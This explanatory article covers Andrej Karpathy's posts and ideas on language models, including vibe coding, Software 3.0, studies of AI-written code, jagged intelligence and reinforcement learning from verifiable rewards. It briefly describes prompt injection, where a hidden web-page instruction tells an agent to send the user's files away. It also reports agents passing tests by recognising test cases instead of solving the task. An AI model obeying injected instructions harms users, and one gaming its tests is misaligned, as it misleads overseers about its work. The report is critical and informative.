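# Andrej Karpathy's X account and its ideas about language models and agents

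## The account, its author and its reach

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and posts on X as @karpathy. He has worked in the field for more than a decade, but many people know him mainly through the account, where he explains how language models work and suggests names for new ways of using them. Some of those names, especially "vibe coding", are now in general use.

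Most of his posts are about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that first learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. This stage, called pretraining, is the largest and gives the model its general knowledge and abilities. Developers then train the model further to answer and act. An agent is an LLM that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, over many steps to complete a task.

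Karpathy earned his doctorate at Stanford under the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, and designed and taught the university's first deep learning course. According to *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职* (杨, 2026), he joined the founding team of OpenAI in 2015 and was Tesla's director of AI from 2017 to 2022, leading the vision team behind its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He returned to OpenAI in 2023, left again in 2024 and founded Eureka Labs, an education company.

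On 19 May 2026 he announced that he had joined Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, he works on the pretraining team and is starting a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. He said he meant to return to education "in time". Descriptions of him as an independent educator therefore fit only the period from 2024 to May 2026. A rumour in July that he had already quit Anthropic was false. It began when users noticed that he had cut his X biography to one line about liking to train large neural networks. He denied it on 26 July, joking, as 杨 reports, that people announce such things with a ten-paragraph farewell essay, not by editing a profile.

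Roytburg (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’*, wrote in May that nearly 2 million people followed Karpathy on X. Views vary widely from post to post. His post about joining Anthropic drew nearly 3 million in its first hour. By late July it had passed 27.7 million, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *卡帕西删除Anthropic简介，入职68天疑似已离职*. That is about 29 times the views of a February 2025 post linking to a free two-hour lecture, which had reached 956,700 after a year and a half.

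The software developer Simon Willison collects Karpathy's remarks on his weblog. *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”* is a fair sample of what Karpathy publishes. His posts range from a sentence or two to the length of an essay, like the one he wrote in October 2025 to clarify what he had said on a podcast. Many report something he has built or measured. In January 2026, for example, he wrote that he could train a model better than OpenAI's GPT-2 in about three hours for $73, whereas the original had cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. He also releases code, such as nanochat, from October 2025, which is about 8,000 lines and can train and run a small ChatGPT-style model for as little as $100 in rented computing. He also links to longer work on his blog or on YouTube.

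### How a name spreads

A term usually starts with something developers have noticed in their own work but have no good word for. Karpathy posts a name for it, or backs someone else's, and explains what it covers. Well-known developers repeat the term with their own examples, and one of them writes it up where people can find it later. Journalists and companies then start using it.

In June 2025, Karpathy endorsed the term "context engineering", which he had not coined. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, had posted that he preferred it to "prompt engineering", the existing term for the craft of wording instructions to an LLM, because the real skill was giving the model everything it needed for a task to be solvable. Karpathy replied with a "+1" and argued that people associate "prompt" with the short requests they type into a chatbot. A serious application, he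 wrote, has to fill the context window, the text a model has in front of it when it produces its next output, with the right information for the next step. That information might include task descriptions, worked examples, retrieved documents, images and other data, tools, and a record of what has happened so far, compacted to fit. He called this work a science, and also an art because it takes a feel for how LLMs behave.

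Willison wrote the exchange up on 27 June and predicted that the term would last, mostly because of its wording rather than who had backed it. He argued that people rarely look up a definition; they guess one from the words, and that guess sticks. They had taken "prompt engineering" to be a pretentious name for typing into a chatbot, but were likely to guess something close to the intended meaning of "context engineering". If Willison is right, Karpathy's contribution was real but limited. He brought a large audience and turned Lütke's preference between two phrases into a list of things an engineer could work on.

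Within weeks of Karpathy's February 2025 post about vibe coding, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and *Ars Technica* had covered the term. Collins Dictionary later made it Word of the Year.

Companies can adopt Karpathy's ideas even faster. In March 2026 he described autoresearch, a setup in which he gave a coding agent the training code of a small language model and left it alone for two days. Roytburg reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. By 11 March Lütke was running a variant on Liquid, the code Shopify uses to turn templates into web pages. Willison reports that after about 120 automated experiments Liquid ran 53% faster on Shopify's benchmark, though hundreds of people had been tuning the code for 20 years. Willison gives much of the credit to Liquid's 974 automated tests, which let the agent check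 that each change had broken nothing. By May the press was calling the method "the Karpathy Loop".

The same few people appear repeatedly in these stories. Lütke supplied one term and was an early user of another idea, and Willison wrote about both. When a handful of respected developers take up a post, it can look to outsiders as if opinion has shifted across the industry.

### When the reach misleads

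People also use Karpathy's name to promote things he had nothing to do with. On 17 August 2026 an X account posted a video, claiming that the week before, Karpathy had put everything he knew into a free two-hour lecture on agents, loops, graphs and self-improving systems. Vonk (2026), in *The thread said last week. The lecture is eighteen months old*, identified the video as "How I Use LLMs", which Karpathy had released on 27 February 2025. It is a general tour of ChatGPT and similar products, and agents, loops and graphs do not come up in it. The topics in the post matched an article on "graph engineering" that the same account had published a week earlier, and the post ended by directing readers to that article.

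When Vonk checked, the post had 559,500 views and 8,000 bookmarks, about three times the number of likes. That fits the post's wording, which told readers they probably didn't have two hours now and should save it. Two replies gave the right date within a day, and X users attached a Community Note, a correction that appears under a post. But a reply praising the lecture got more than ten times as many views as the correction below it.

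Vonk found several accounts using the same template that week. Some cited a 2023 Stanford lecture in which Karpathy explains that the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, removed an older component and kept only the part called attention. These accounts presented this as advice to delete everything and keep "Graph". In correcting them, Vonk wrongly wrote that Karpathy had never worked at Anthropic. Karpathy had joined three months earlier, and the copycat post Vonk was criticising was right on that one point.

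Karpathy himself made a mistake about Moltbook at the end of January 2026. Moltbook was a site modelled on Reddit where AI agents posted and people could only watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht founded it and built it with his own agent. Many of the agents on the site ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer with access to files and messaging apps. Karpathy called what was happening on Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. In AI forecasts, "takeoff" is the moment when machine progress escapes human control.

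Karpathy posted the comment with screenshots of a Moltbook post that asked for private spaces where agents could talk without people watching. MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post, according to Business Today (2026). Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* also reports that the screenshots were fake, and that several popular posts about agents wanting privacy seem to have been advertising commercial services.

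Karpathy soon wrote a longer post in reply to people who accused him of hype. Its text is preserved in a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. He agreed that the site was "a dumpster fire", full of spam, scams and posts that people had prompted agents to write for attention. He advised against running the software, which he had tried only on an isolated machine, and wrote that "even then I was scared". He still thought the trend mattered. About 150,000 capable agents, each with its own data, tools and instructions, now shared one place to write, and he thought nobody could foresee what larger networks would do. He suggested that text might spread from agent to agent like a virus. He conceded that he might be overhyping the site as it stood, but said he was not overhyping large networks of agents "in principle".

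Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports this as backtracking, which is only partly right, because Karpathy withdrew his enthusiasm for the site but kept his prediction. Elon Musk had quoted a long post of Karpathy's about Moltbook, apparently this one, and according to Daily Dot he added the comment "Just the very early stages of the singularity". Musk's comment gave readers little sign of how many warnings came with Karpathy's view.

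The size of the network was also doubtful. According to Huamani, the site soon claimed more than 1.6 million agents, but researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database. One of the researchers, Gal Nagli, had told his own agent to register a million users. These figures are later than Karpathy's figure of 150,000 and do not refute it, but they weaken the argument he built on it, because dozens of agents under one owner are unlikely to have dozens of separate stores of knowledge. One Hacker News commenter who had read the threads said the agents mostly talked past one another.

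It remains unclear how much of Moltbook was human work. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes the view that nothing happened there without explicit human direction. Platformer thought bots did write much of it, partly because the blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent and got posts that read like the rest. Either way, the evidence Karpathy first pointed to was worthless. But his security warning was sound, because the Wiz researchers found that the site exposed 35,000 email addresses, along with credentials that let anyone pose as any agent.

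### Independence and the Claude Slack post

In March 2026, two months before Karpathy joined Anthropic, the host Sarah Guo asked him on the podcast No Priors why he was not at one of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. He said that people inside a lab have a large financial stake in a technology they expect to change humanity. He added that there are things they can't say and things the organisation would like them to say, and that they feel this pressure even though nobody forces them. He felt "more aligned with humanity" outside, and he doubted that an employee would have much influence over a lab when the stakes became really high.

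He also saw a drawback to working outside the labs. Because they are closed and the newest work happens in them, he thought an outsider's judgment starts to drift. He said this made him nervous, and that spending time inside a lab, and perhaps leaving again afterward, might be a good arrangement. His move in May was consistent with this, but it put him under the same pressures he had publicly described.

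On 23 June Anthropic released Claude Tag, which puts Claude into the workplace messaging service Slack. A user mentions @Claude as they would a colleague, and the model reads the channel, breaks the task into steps, calls tools and keeps working while the team talks. 量子位 reports that Karpathy called it the third major redesign of how people use LLMs. The first was the chat box on a website, the second was the personal agent that works on one person's machine, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and the third was an agent inside a team.

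Many long-time followers thought a chatbot in Slack did not deserve that description. Some said Karpathy had become a "company man". The sharper complaint was that he had become known for teaching people to build neural networks from scratch, but was now praising a product whose weights, training data and inner workings Anthropic keeps private.

The defence is that a team channel gives the agent shared context, which follows from the argument about context engineering. Someone using a chat box has to gather the relevant background and paste it in. A personal agent can fetch some of it, but only from what one person can reach. In a team channel, the background is already there in colleagues' messages to each other, and everyone can see what the agent was asked and correct it. This changes how the work is organised. Whether it ranks with the first two changes depends on how much of people's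 work moves into such channels, which nobody could have known on launch day.

There is also evidence that he was not simply repeating his employer's message. In February 2026, before he worked for Anthropic, he called "claws", persistent agents of the OpenClaw type that people reach through messaging apps, a new layer on top of LLM agents. The Slack post reads like a continuation of that idea. He had also been open about liking Anthropic's models, and Roytburg notes that the vibe coding post cited one.

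Since May, readers can infer less from what he leaves out. In October 2025 he could write that Claude Code and its OpenAI rival had been no net help on nanochat. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter supporting openly downloadable models, and OpenAI and Google signed later. Anthropic did not sign, and he took no public position. He may have had nothing to add, but an outsider can't tell whether that was the reason or whether he was under the kind of pressure he had described in March.

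During the dispute over Claude Tag in June, Karpathy complained about X. Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk backs Andrej Karpathy amid Claude AI debate*, quotes him as writing that in almost two decades on the site he had never seen it "this toxic and Reddit-like". He blamed the recommendation algorithm, which he thought was training people to behave that way, and said this was the main reason he was visiting and posting less. Musk, who owns X, replied that the algorithm needed a complete overhaul.

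## Programming in English: vibe coding and Software 3.0

In January 2023 Karpathy posted that the hottest new programming language was English. On 2 February 2025 he described what programming that way was like and called it "vibe coding".

The post is casual, but it describes a procedure anyone could follow. Karpathy worked in Cursor, a code editor with an LLM built in, and dictated his requests through speech-recognition software. For example, he asked it to halve the padding on a sidebar because he was too lazy to find the setting himself. Cursor shows the model's changes as a diff, which marks the lines added and removed so that the programmer can accept or reject them. Karpathy always chose "Accept All" and had stopped reading the diffs. If an error message appeared, he pasted it in without comment, and that usually fixed the problem. When the model couldn't fix a bug, he worked around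 it or asked for random changes until it went away.

In the full text, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy admits that the code grew beyond his usual comprehension. He calls the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". It is limited to such projects because someone who never reads the code learns of a mistake only when something visibly goes wrong. Few other mistakes matter in a weekend project with one user, but an online shop can let any visitor read its customers' addresses without showing the owner an error message or any other sign of a problem.

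### MenuGen

In April 2025 Karpathy tried vibe coding a web app that other people could use. The app, MenuGen, takes a photo of a restaurant menu and generates a picture of each dish. Karpathy had almost no experience of web development. *Vibe coding MenuGen* says that Cursor and Claude wrote all of the code and that he doesn't really know how it works. The pages appeared so fast that he felt 80% finished when he was closer to 20%. He later said that the demo took a few hours and that turning it into a real service took another week.

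He spent most of that week in his browser, not in the code editor. The app relied on one outside service to read the menu and another to draw the dishes. Each required an account and a secret key, and each limited how much new users could do. Claude kept suggesting commands that the services had since changed. When he moved the app from his own computer to a web host, it stopped working, and he took an hour to discover that the file holding his keys had been left out of the upload, as it should be. To let people log in with Google, he had to buy a domain name, change its records and register the app with Google, and he thought of giving up. He never added a database, so refreshing the page wiped the results, and a long menu could make the app time out.

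The most revealing fault was in the payment code, where Claude had matched each purchase to a user by email address. A customer who gave the payment company one address and logged in with another could pay and receive nothing. A quick test with a single address would have passed. Karpathy noticed the flaw because he was watching what Claude did, which people aren't supposed to do in pure vibe coding, and he told Claude to use a unique user ID instead. He concluded that vibe coding a full web app was "not a good idea for anything of actual importance", though he was amazed that he could do it at all.

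### Software 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0

Two months later, Karpathy (2025) put programming in English into a longer history in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk at the startup investor Y Combinator's AI Startup School. He distinguished three kinds of program and illustrated all three with the task of deciding whether a piece of text, such as a product review, is positive.

In Software 1.0, a programmer writes the rules. A program might count words like "excellent" and "dreadful" and compare the totals. It will misjudge "not dreadful at all" until someone adds a rule for "not".

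In Software 2.0, the programmer collects thousands of reviews already marked positive or negative and trains a neural network on them. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network gets most of the examples right. These weights are the program, and nobody writes them by hand. The programmer improves the program mainly by improving the examples.

In Software 3.0, the programmer asks an LLM in plain English whether the review is positive, perhaps with a few worked examples. The prompt is the program, and the programmer can change it by editing a sentence. The programmer doesn't have to collect a dataset, but every review requires a call to the model, and the model may fail in ways that are hard to predict.

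Karpathy had introduced Software 2.0 in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, where he argued that neural networks changed how people develop software and were not just another tool for sorting data. In the talk, his evidence came from Tesla's Autopilot. As its neural network improved, it took over tasks such as combining images from different cameras, and the team deleted the hand-written code that had done them. He thought Software 3.0 was now spreading through existing programs in the same way. He still advised students to learn all three, since each has its advantages.

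Vibe coding and Software 3.0 both begin with a request in English, but a vibe coder gets ordinary code that runs without the LLM, while in Software 3.0 the LLM does the job itself each time. MenuGen, for example, has existed in both forms. Karpathy's original was a conventional web app, although he already wondered whether it should have been just a prompt. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach describes a version Karpathy came across later that replaces the app with a single request: the user gives Google's Gemini a photo of the menu and asks it to place pictures of the dishes on it.

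Few programs are as easy to replace as MenuGen. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering*, objects that operating-system kernels, browsers, games and most business logic still run on deterministic code, which gives the same output for the same input. He argues that the way people produce that code has changed, with LLM assistants involved in nearly every change, and calls this "Software 1.5". He is right about what computers run, and vibe coding supports his objection, since every vibe-coded app adds more ordinary code. A bank, for example, wants the same sum to give the same answer every time, so it has little reason to ask an LLM to do it.

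Wang (2025), who had written about Software 3.0 before the talk, raises a different objection in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*. He thinks Karpathy puts too much weight on prompts, and argues that the most effective builders combine ordinary code with models. Wang's view seems to describe products like Cursor better, and it is consistent with Karpathy's own advice on building them.

### The operating system and the autonomy slider

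Karpathy's advice starts from a comparison between LLMs and operating systems. The LLM does the computing, as a processor would, and its context window is the working memory. A few companies sell closed models, as Microsoft and Apple sell closed operating systems, while models anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, might grow into something like Linux. Cursor can run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, much as one application can run on Windows or a Mac. Because running LLMs is still expensive, people share large machines over a network, as they did in the 1960s.

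The comparison is loose, since it makes the LLM both the processor and the operating system, but Karpathy used it to make a practical argument. He likened chatting with an LLM to typing commands into a terminal. Most people prefer an application, and a good one collects the context, coordinates several calls to models and presents the results so that a person can check them at a glance.

He also wanted the application to have an "autonomy slider", so that the user can decide how much work to give the model, depending on the task. In Cursor, the lowest setting completes the line a programmer is typing. At higher settings, the model rewrites a selected passage or a whole file, and at the highest, an agent can change anything in the project.

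His reason was that the model generates work and a person verifies it, and the person is slower. An agent may write 1,000 lines in moments, but Karpathy would still have to make sure they had no bugs or security holes. He therefore asked for small changes, one at a time, and displays that made checking faster, which is nearly the opposite of "Accept All". In the same talk he recommended vibe coding for a custom app on a Saturday, but said it was no way to get real work done. Wang records him saying that a demo has to work in only one case, while a product has to work in all of them.

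### How the term spread and changed

The phrase existed before Karpathy used it. *Word: vibecoding, vibe coding* (O'Toole, 2025) identifies a Twitter account with that name from 2009, though the name meant something else. Karpathy's sense reached *The New York Times* on 27 February 2025, 25 days after his post, in an article by Kevin Roose. Merriam-Webster listed it as slang in March, and the Collins award followed later that year. Karpathy said in June that he had expected the post to fizzle.

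Researchers soon used the term in paper titles, including *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025). In that paper, Zhao, Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 survey of subscribers to The Information, a technology news site, in which nearly 75% of respondents said they were vibe coding. Those readers are not typical of the public, but the practice spread far beyond them. By early 2026 Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions, reported more than 8 million users and over 100,000 new apps a day.

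The meaning of "vibe coding" shifted almost at once. Karpathy was a skilled programmer who chose not to look at the code, but Roose, who says he can't write a line of code, presented vibe coding as a way for hobbyists without technical skills to build apps by typing prompts. Others began to apply the term to any code an LLM had written.

Willison tried to keep the narrower sense of the term. On 6 March he argued that a programmer who has reviewed, tested and understood every line is only using the LLM as a typing assistant, not vibe coding. By 23 March he felt he was "losing the battle" and complained that people hadn't read to the end of Karpathy's post. He called this change in meaning "semantic diffusion", a phrase the software writer Martin Fowler coined in 2006 for terms that lose their definition as they spread.

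Karpathy replied that definitions would take time to settle. He said he used the term when he felt like the dog in a popular animated image, which wags its tail at a car engine with no idea what it is doing. He rarely went that far, he added, and more often still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked. His reply supported Willison's definition, but the broad sense remained in use.

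The two meanings now make research on vibe coding harder to interpret. A finding about people who build apps without checking them may not apply to a professional who reads every change, even though both might say they are vibe coding.

### What studies of AI-written code have found

The clearest evidence about security comes from apps that agents built almost alone. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched public code for traces of Claude Code and Lovable. They kept 9,041 projects in which AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of all commits and lines. Of these, 984 were live web apps, and the researchers picked 200 of them at random. AI auditors examined each app four times and produced 11,150 raw reports. The researchers removed duplicates and false alarms, and two of them checked each remaining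 case by hand, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities.

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. The researchers rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. The most common kind, found in 64% of the apps, was broken access control, where the app fails to check whether a user is allowed to see or change something. In one live app, the agent had left itself a note to add password checking later. Anyone who entered a registered email address could log in, and the builder could have done so every day without noticing the problem.

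Deng and colleagues did not audit a matching set of apps written by people, so the 91% can't show that agents do worse than hurried or inexperienced programmers. They also recorded who wrote the code but not whether anyone read it. The pace suggests that few people did, since the median project had 8,254 lines and the median time from first commit to last was just over eight days.

Zhao and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They gave agents 186 tasks from open-source projects, each asking for a feature that a human programmer had once written insecurely and someone had later fixed. Separate tests checked whether the new code worked and whether it was secure. The agent with the most working solutions, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Because the researchers chose features that a human had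 already written insecurely, these figures don't measure the error rate in everyday work.

When the researchers told the same agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose only slightly, to 15.1%, and the share that worked at all fell slightly. All the models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Within the study, though, greater ability did not bring an equal gain in security. In one setup, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on tasks that every model could solve, its code was secure only 1.3 times as often.

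Evidence on maintenance is thinner and less alarming. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which developers extended, by hand, code that someone else had written with or without an AI assistant. It found no reliable difference in how efficiently they worked. Code from habitual AI users was in somewhat better condition after the extension, although the original author's skill mattered more. The AI-assisted code came from capable developers, so the trial provides little evidence about code that nobody has read. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (September 2026) still described the long-term effects as poorly understood, because most studies examine code at one moment and don't follow it through later releases.

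Speed has also proved hard to measure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, ran a trial between February and June 2025. According to Willison, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%), although they believed it had saved them time.

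METR (2026) reported a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers were 4% faster, but neither result ruled out zero effect. A larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason. One admitted avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR concluded that AI probably did make developers faster by early 2026, but that its data were only weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown is a finding about early 2025, and people who cite it as current are misusing it.

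Code can also pass its tests without being good enough to keep. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, grades agents' code changes with automatic tests. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes written by agents from 2024 and 2025. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so some of the rejected changes might have needed only another revision.

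Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released *FrontierCode 2.0* on 27 October 2026. It applies the maintainers' standard to current models. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. They wrote criteria for whether a change works, suits the existing code and handles what the request only implies. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and other solutions get a weighted score, so the average is not the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

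Claude Opus 5.5 came first at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. No other model in Cognition's published comparison reached 30%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. Among other things, the graders check whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also finds it elsewhere. Deng and colleagues had traced 110 vulnerabilities to that kind of oversight. In one app, the agent had added a key check to new entry points but left 11 old ones open.

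Human-written code is also an imperfect standard. During task preparation, Cognition's auditing agent found a security hole in code that one of the projects had already accepted.

### Agentic engineering

In February 2026, a year after the vibe coding post, Karpathy recalled that models in early 2025 had been weak enough that the method mostly suited fun projects and demos. Professionals were now routinely using agents, with more supervision, and he thought their work needed a different name. His favourite was "agentic engineering". He used "agentic" because people were mostly directing agents instead of writing code themselves, and "engineering" because doing this well takes expertise, which a person can learn and improve.

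In April he distinguished more sharply between vibe coding and agentic engineering. Vibe coding raises the floor by letting people make software who never could before. Agentic engineering holds professional software to the same quality standard as before, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The distinction is sound, but it works only if people know which of the two they are doing. Willison warned in March 2025 that there is often pressure to put a good enough prototype into production. About 11% of the projects that Deng and colleagues collected were live on the internet, where a careless weekend project can expose strangers' data as easily as a company's product can.

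Professionals still have plenty to check. Dubach quotes Karpathy as saying that agents' code sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack". It worked but was bloated, full of copied passages and built on brittle abstractions. Dubach adds that nothing fundamental prevents the labs from training models to have better taste in code, but that they hadn't done so yet.

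## How he explains the uneven abilities of language models

A model that can restructure a large program may also make a mistake a beginner would catch, so professionals still have to check what agents write. Karpathy has offered several explanations for this unevenness since 2024. The early ones are based on the text models learn from, and the later ones on the exercises and rewards labs use in training.

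### Simulated people

In his June 2025 talk on Software 3.0, Karpathy discussed what he calls LLM psychology. Circleback's *Andrej Karpathy Keynote at YC AI Startup School*, which is machine-made notes, records that he described LLMs as "stochastic simulations of people", or "people spirits". "Stochastic" means involving chance. The model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, then picks one partly at random. People wrote most of the text it learned from, so a model that predicts this text well also reproduces how people explain, argue and apologise.

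The model has also been trained on far more text than anyone could read. Karpathy compared its recall to that of the main character in the film *Rain Man*, who memorises phone books. He also listed the deficits that come with this recall.

The best-known weakness is hallucination, where the model states something false as fluently as something true. A user who asks for a court ruling to support an argument may get the parties, year and page number of a case that never happened, because a citation usually comes next in that kind of text.

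Models often can't tell whether they know something, which makes this worse. In a July 2024 post, which Wang quotes, Karpathy blamed developers for training models only to imitate answers that human labellers had written. A labeller who knows the answer writes it with confidence, and the model can learn to sound confident without knowing the answer. He pointed to Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 for a better method. Meta's developers asked the model about facts from its own training data, found questions it kept getting wrong, and trained it to decline them.

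Karpathy compared working with a language model to working with someone who has anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. If a user corrects the way a model numbers the company's invoices on Monday, the model may make the same mistake in a new conversation on Tuesday. Its weights stay fixed after training, and the correction was only in Monday's context window. Karpathy thought ChatGPT's Memory feature, which stores facts about a user, was a crude first remedy. He suggested that a model should also write down general lessons about solving problems and read them at the start of later tasks, which he called "system prompt learning". Coding agents already do something similar when they keep notes in a file.

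The last deficit is gullibility. An agent asked to summarise a web page may find a hidden instruction there to send the user's files to a stranger. The model receives both the user's request and the hidden instruction as text, and it may obey both. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

The idea of simulated people explains the recall and the fluent mistakes fairly well. It explains jagged intelligence, another item on Karpathy's list, less well, because a person who can solve advanced mathematics problems can also compare two decimals.

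### Jagged intelligence and the jagged frontier

In the same post of 25 July 2024, Karpathy introduced the term "jagged intelligence" for the uneven abilities of language models. The best models of the time could solve complex mathematics problems, but one had just given the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. That example is dated and isn't evidence of a weakness in current models. Karpathy was interested in how the pattern differs from human development. In people, he wrote, many kinds of knowledge and skill improve together from birth to adulthood, so an observer can guess one ability from another. Such guesses often fail with an LLM. He didn't think the problem was fundamental, and advised people to keep a human in the loop in the meantime.

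He wrote that he had come up with the word, but other researchers had used "jagged" for AI ten months earlier. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, reported an experiment that randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting. On 18 realistic tasks that suited the model, such as proposing and marketing a new product, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher.

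The researchers designed another task to be beyond the model's abilities. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes that changed what the figures meant. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without.

The two terms overlap, but the experiment measured people working with a model, while Karpathy was describing the model itself. The "frontier" separates tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks that seem about as hard but where it does harm. Its position also depends on the worker, who may catch the model's mistake or be misled by it. Someone who knows where a model fails can use it without harm, even if it is as jagged as Karpathy says.

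### Ghosts and animals

In October 2025, after listening to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interview Richard Sutton, Karpathy returned to the question of what kind of thing an LLM is. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things and receiving rewards. His well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods which gain from more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Many LLM researchers think their models prove him right. Sutton disagrees, because LLMs depend on human text, which is finite and carries human biases. He wants machines that learn from their own experience, as animals do.

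Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, replied that animals don't start from nothing either. A zebra can run after its mother within an hour of birth, and it could not have learned that by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution had already encoded most of that ability in its DNA. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a network on documents from the internet, and Karpathy called this pretraining "our crappy evolution". It gives the network a starting point for reinforcement learning. The result is a "ghost", an imperfect copy distilled from human documents, and it might differ from an animal as a plane differs from a bird.

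He held these views with what he called "double digit percent uncertainty", and Sutton still disagrees with them. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

A month later, in *The space of minds*, Karpathy connected jaggedness to the different pressures that shape animals and LLMs. He argued that evolution pushes animals towards general ability because they face many different tasks, and failing at any one of them can be fatal. An LLM's survival isn't at stake when it miscounts the letters in "strawberry". Its training rewards it for imitating text, solving set problems and winning users' approval, and it can do all three with large gaps elsewhere. That December, Karpathy acknowledged that the difference is a matter of degree when he shared a drawing in which human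 intelligence is also jagged, with peaks in other places.

One objection is that these psychological words mislead. "Amnesia" suggests that the model has lost a faculty that its developers in fact never built. "Hallucination" suggests a malfunction, although the model produces true and false sentences by the same process. Karpathy wants people to stop thinking of LLMs as animals, yet in the same essay he writes that a model "deeply craves an upvote from the average user". A reader could easily take this as a claim about feelings, but he means that companies keep the versions users rate highly.

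Karpathy's metaphors do the least harm where a mechanism can replace them. Fixed weights and a temporary context window fully explain the "amnesia", and the comparison with a forgetful colleague only makes the explanation easier to remember. "Ghost" is harder to replace and less useful for prediction. When an interviewer asked in April 2026 what the idea changes in practice, Karpathy said he didn't know whether it had "direct practical power". It mostly made him suspicious of the system and keen to test it.

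### What a model can practise

Karpathy's next explanation, in *Verifiability* (2025), was more specific. He wrote that someone forecasting in the 1980s which jobs computers would take over should have asked which tasks people could write down as exact rules, as in bookkeeping. For neural networks, he thought the better question was whether a task's result can be checked automatically. A model can practise a task if it can start again from the same point, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each. Models improve quickly at such tasks, perhaps beyond the level of top experts. On other tasks, their progress depends on imitation or on skills happening to carry over.

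The training method behind this is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Suppose the task is to repair a booking program that lets two guests reserve the same room. The developers give the model the program and a request to fix it, but keep a set of tests hidden. The model makes ten attempts, each on a fresh copy of the program, and the attempts differ because its output is partly random. Two attempts pass every test and score 1, while the other eight score 0.

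In a simple version of the method, the training software subtracts the average score, 0.2, from each result, so the two successful attempts get +0.8 and the failures get −0.2. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, and moves on to another task.

Nobody has shown the model how to find the fault. If the successful attempts began by reproducing the double booking, training makes that habit slightly more common, and such habits build up over many thousands of tasks. If all ten attempts fail, every result equals the average and the model learns nothing, so developers need hard tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

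In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) credited most of that year's progress to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model's answers are checked automatically. Models trained this way learned to break problems into steps and to back up after a mistake. Developers would have struggled to teach these skills by example because they didn't know which steps would suit a model. Earlier training on human preferences had to be short, but automatic checks allowed much longer runs, and labs used computing power for these runs that they had meant for pretraining.

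His reason was that such rewards are "non-gameable", which is too strong. A model can pass tests by writing code that recognises the test cases, and METR's study of project maintainers showed how much tests can miss.

A model can restart an essay as easily as the booking task and write hundreds of versions with little compute, but those versions are hard to score. A program can count words and check spelling, but it can't test whether an argument is sound. Human readers are slow and disagree with one another. Karpathy has suggested a council of LLM judges, which would be fast, but a model trained on their scores may learn to produce whatever they happen to score highly, such as length or a confident tone.

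The same difference exists within programming. Tests can show that code works but not that it is elegant. Karpathy's microGPT trains and runs a tiny language model from one Python file. When he asked LLMs to help him simplify it further, they couldn't. He suspected that their training didn't adequately reward good taste in code.

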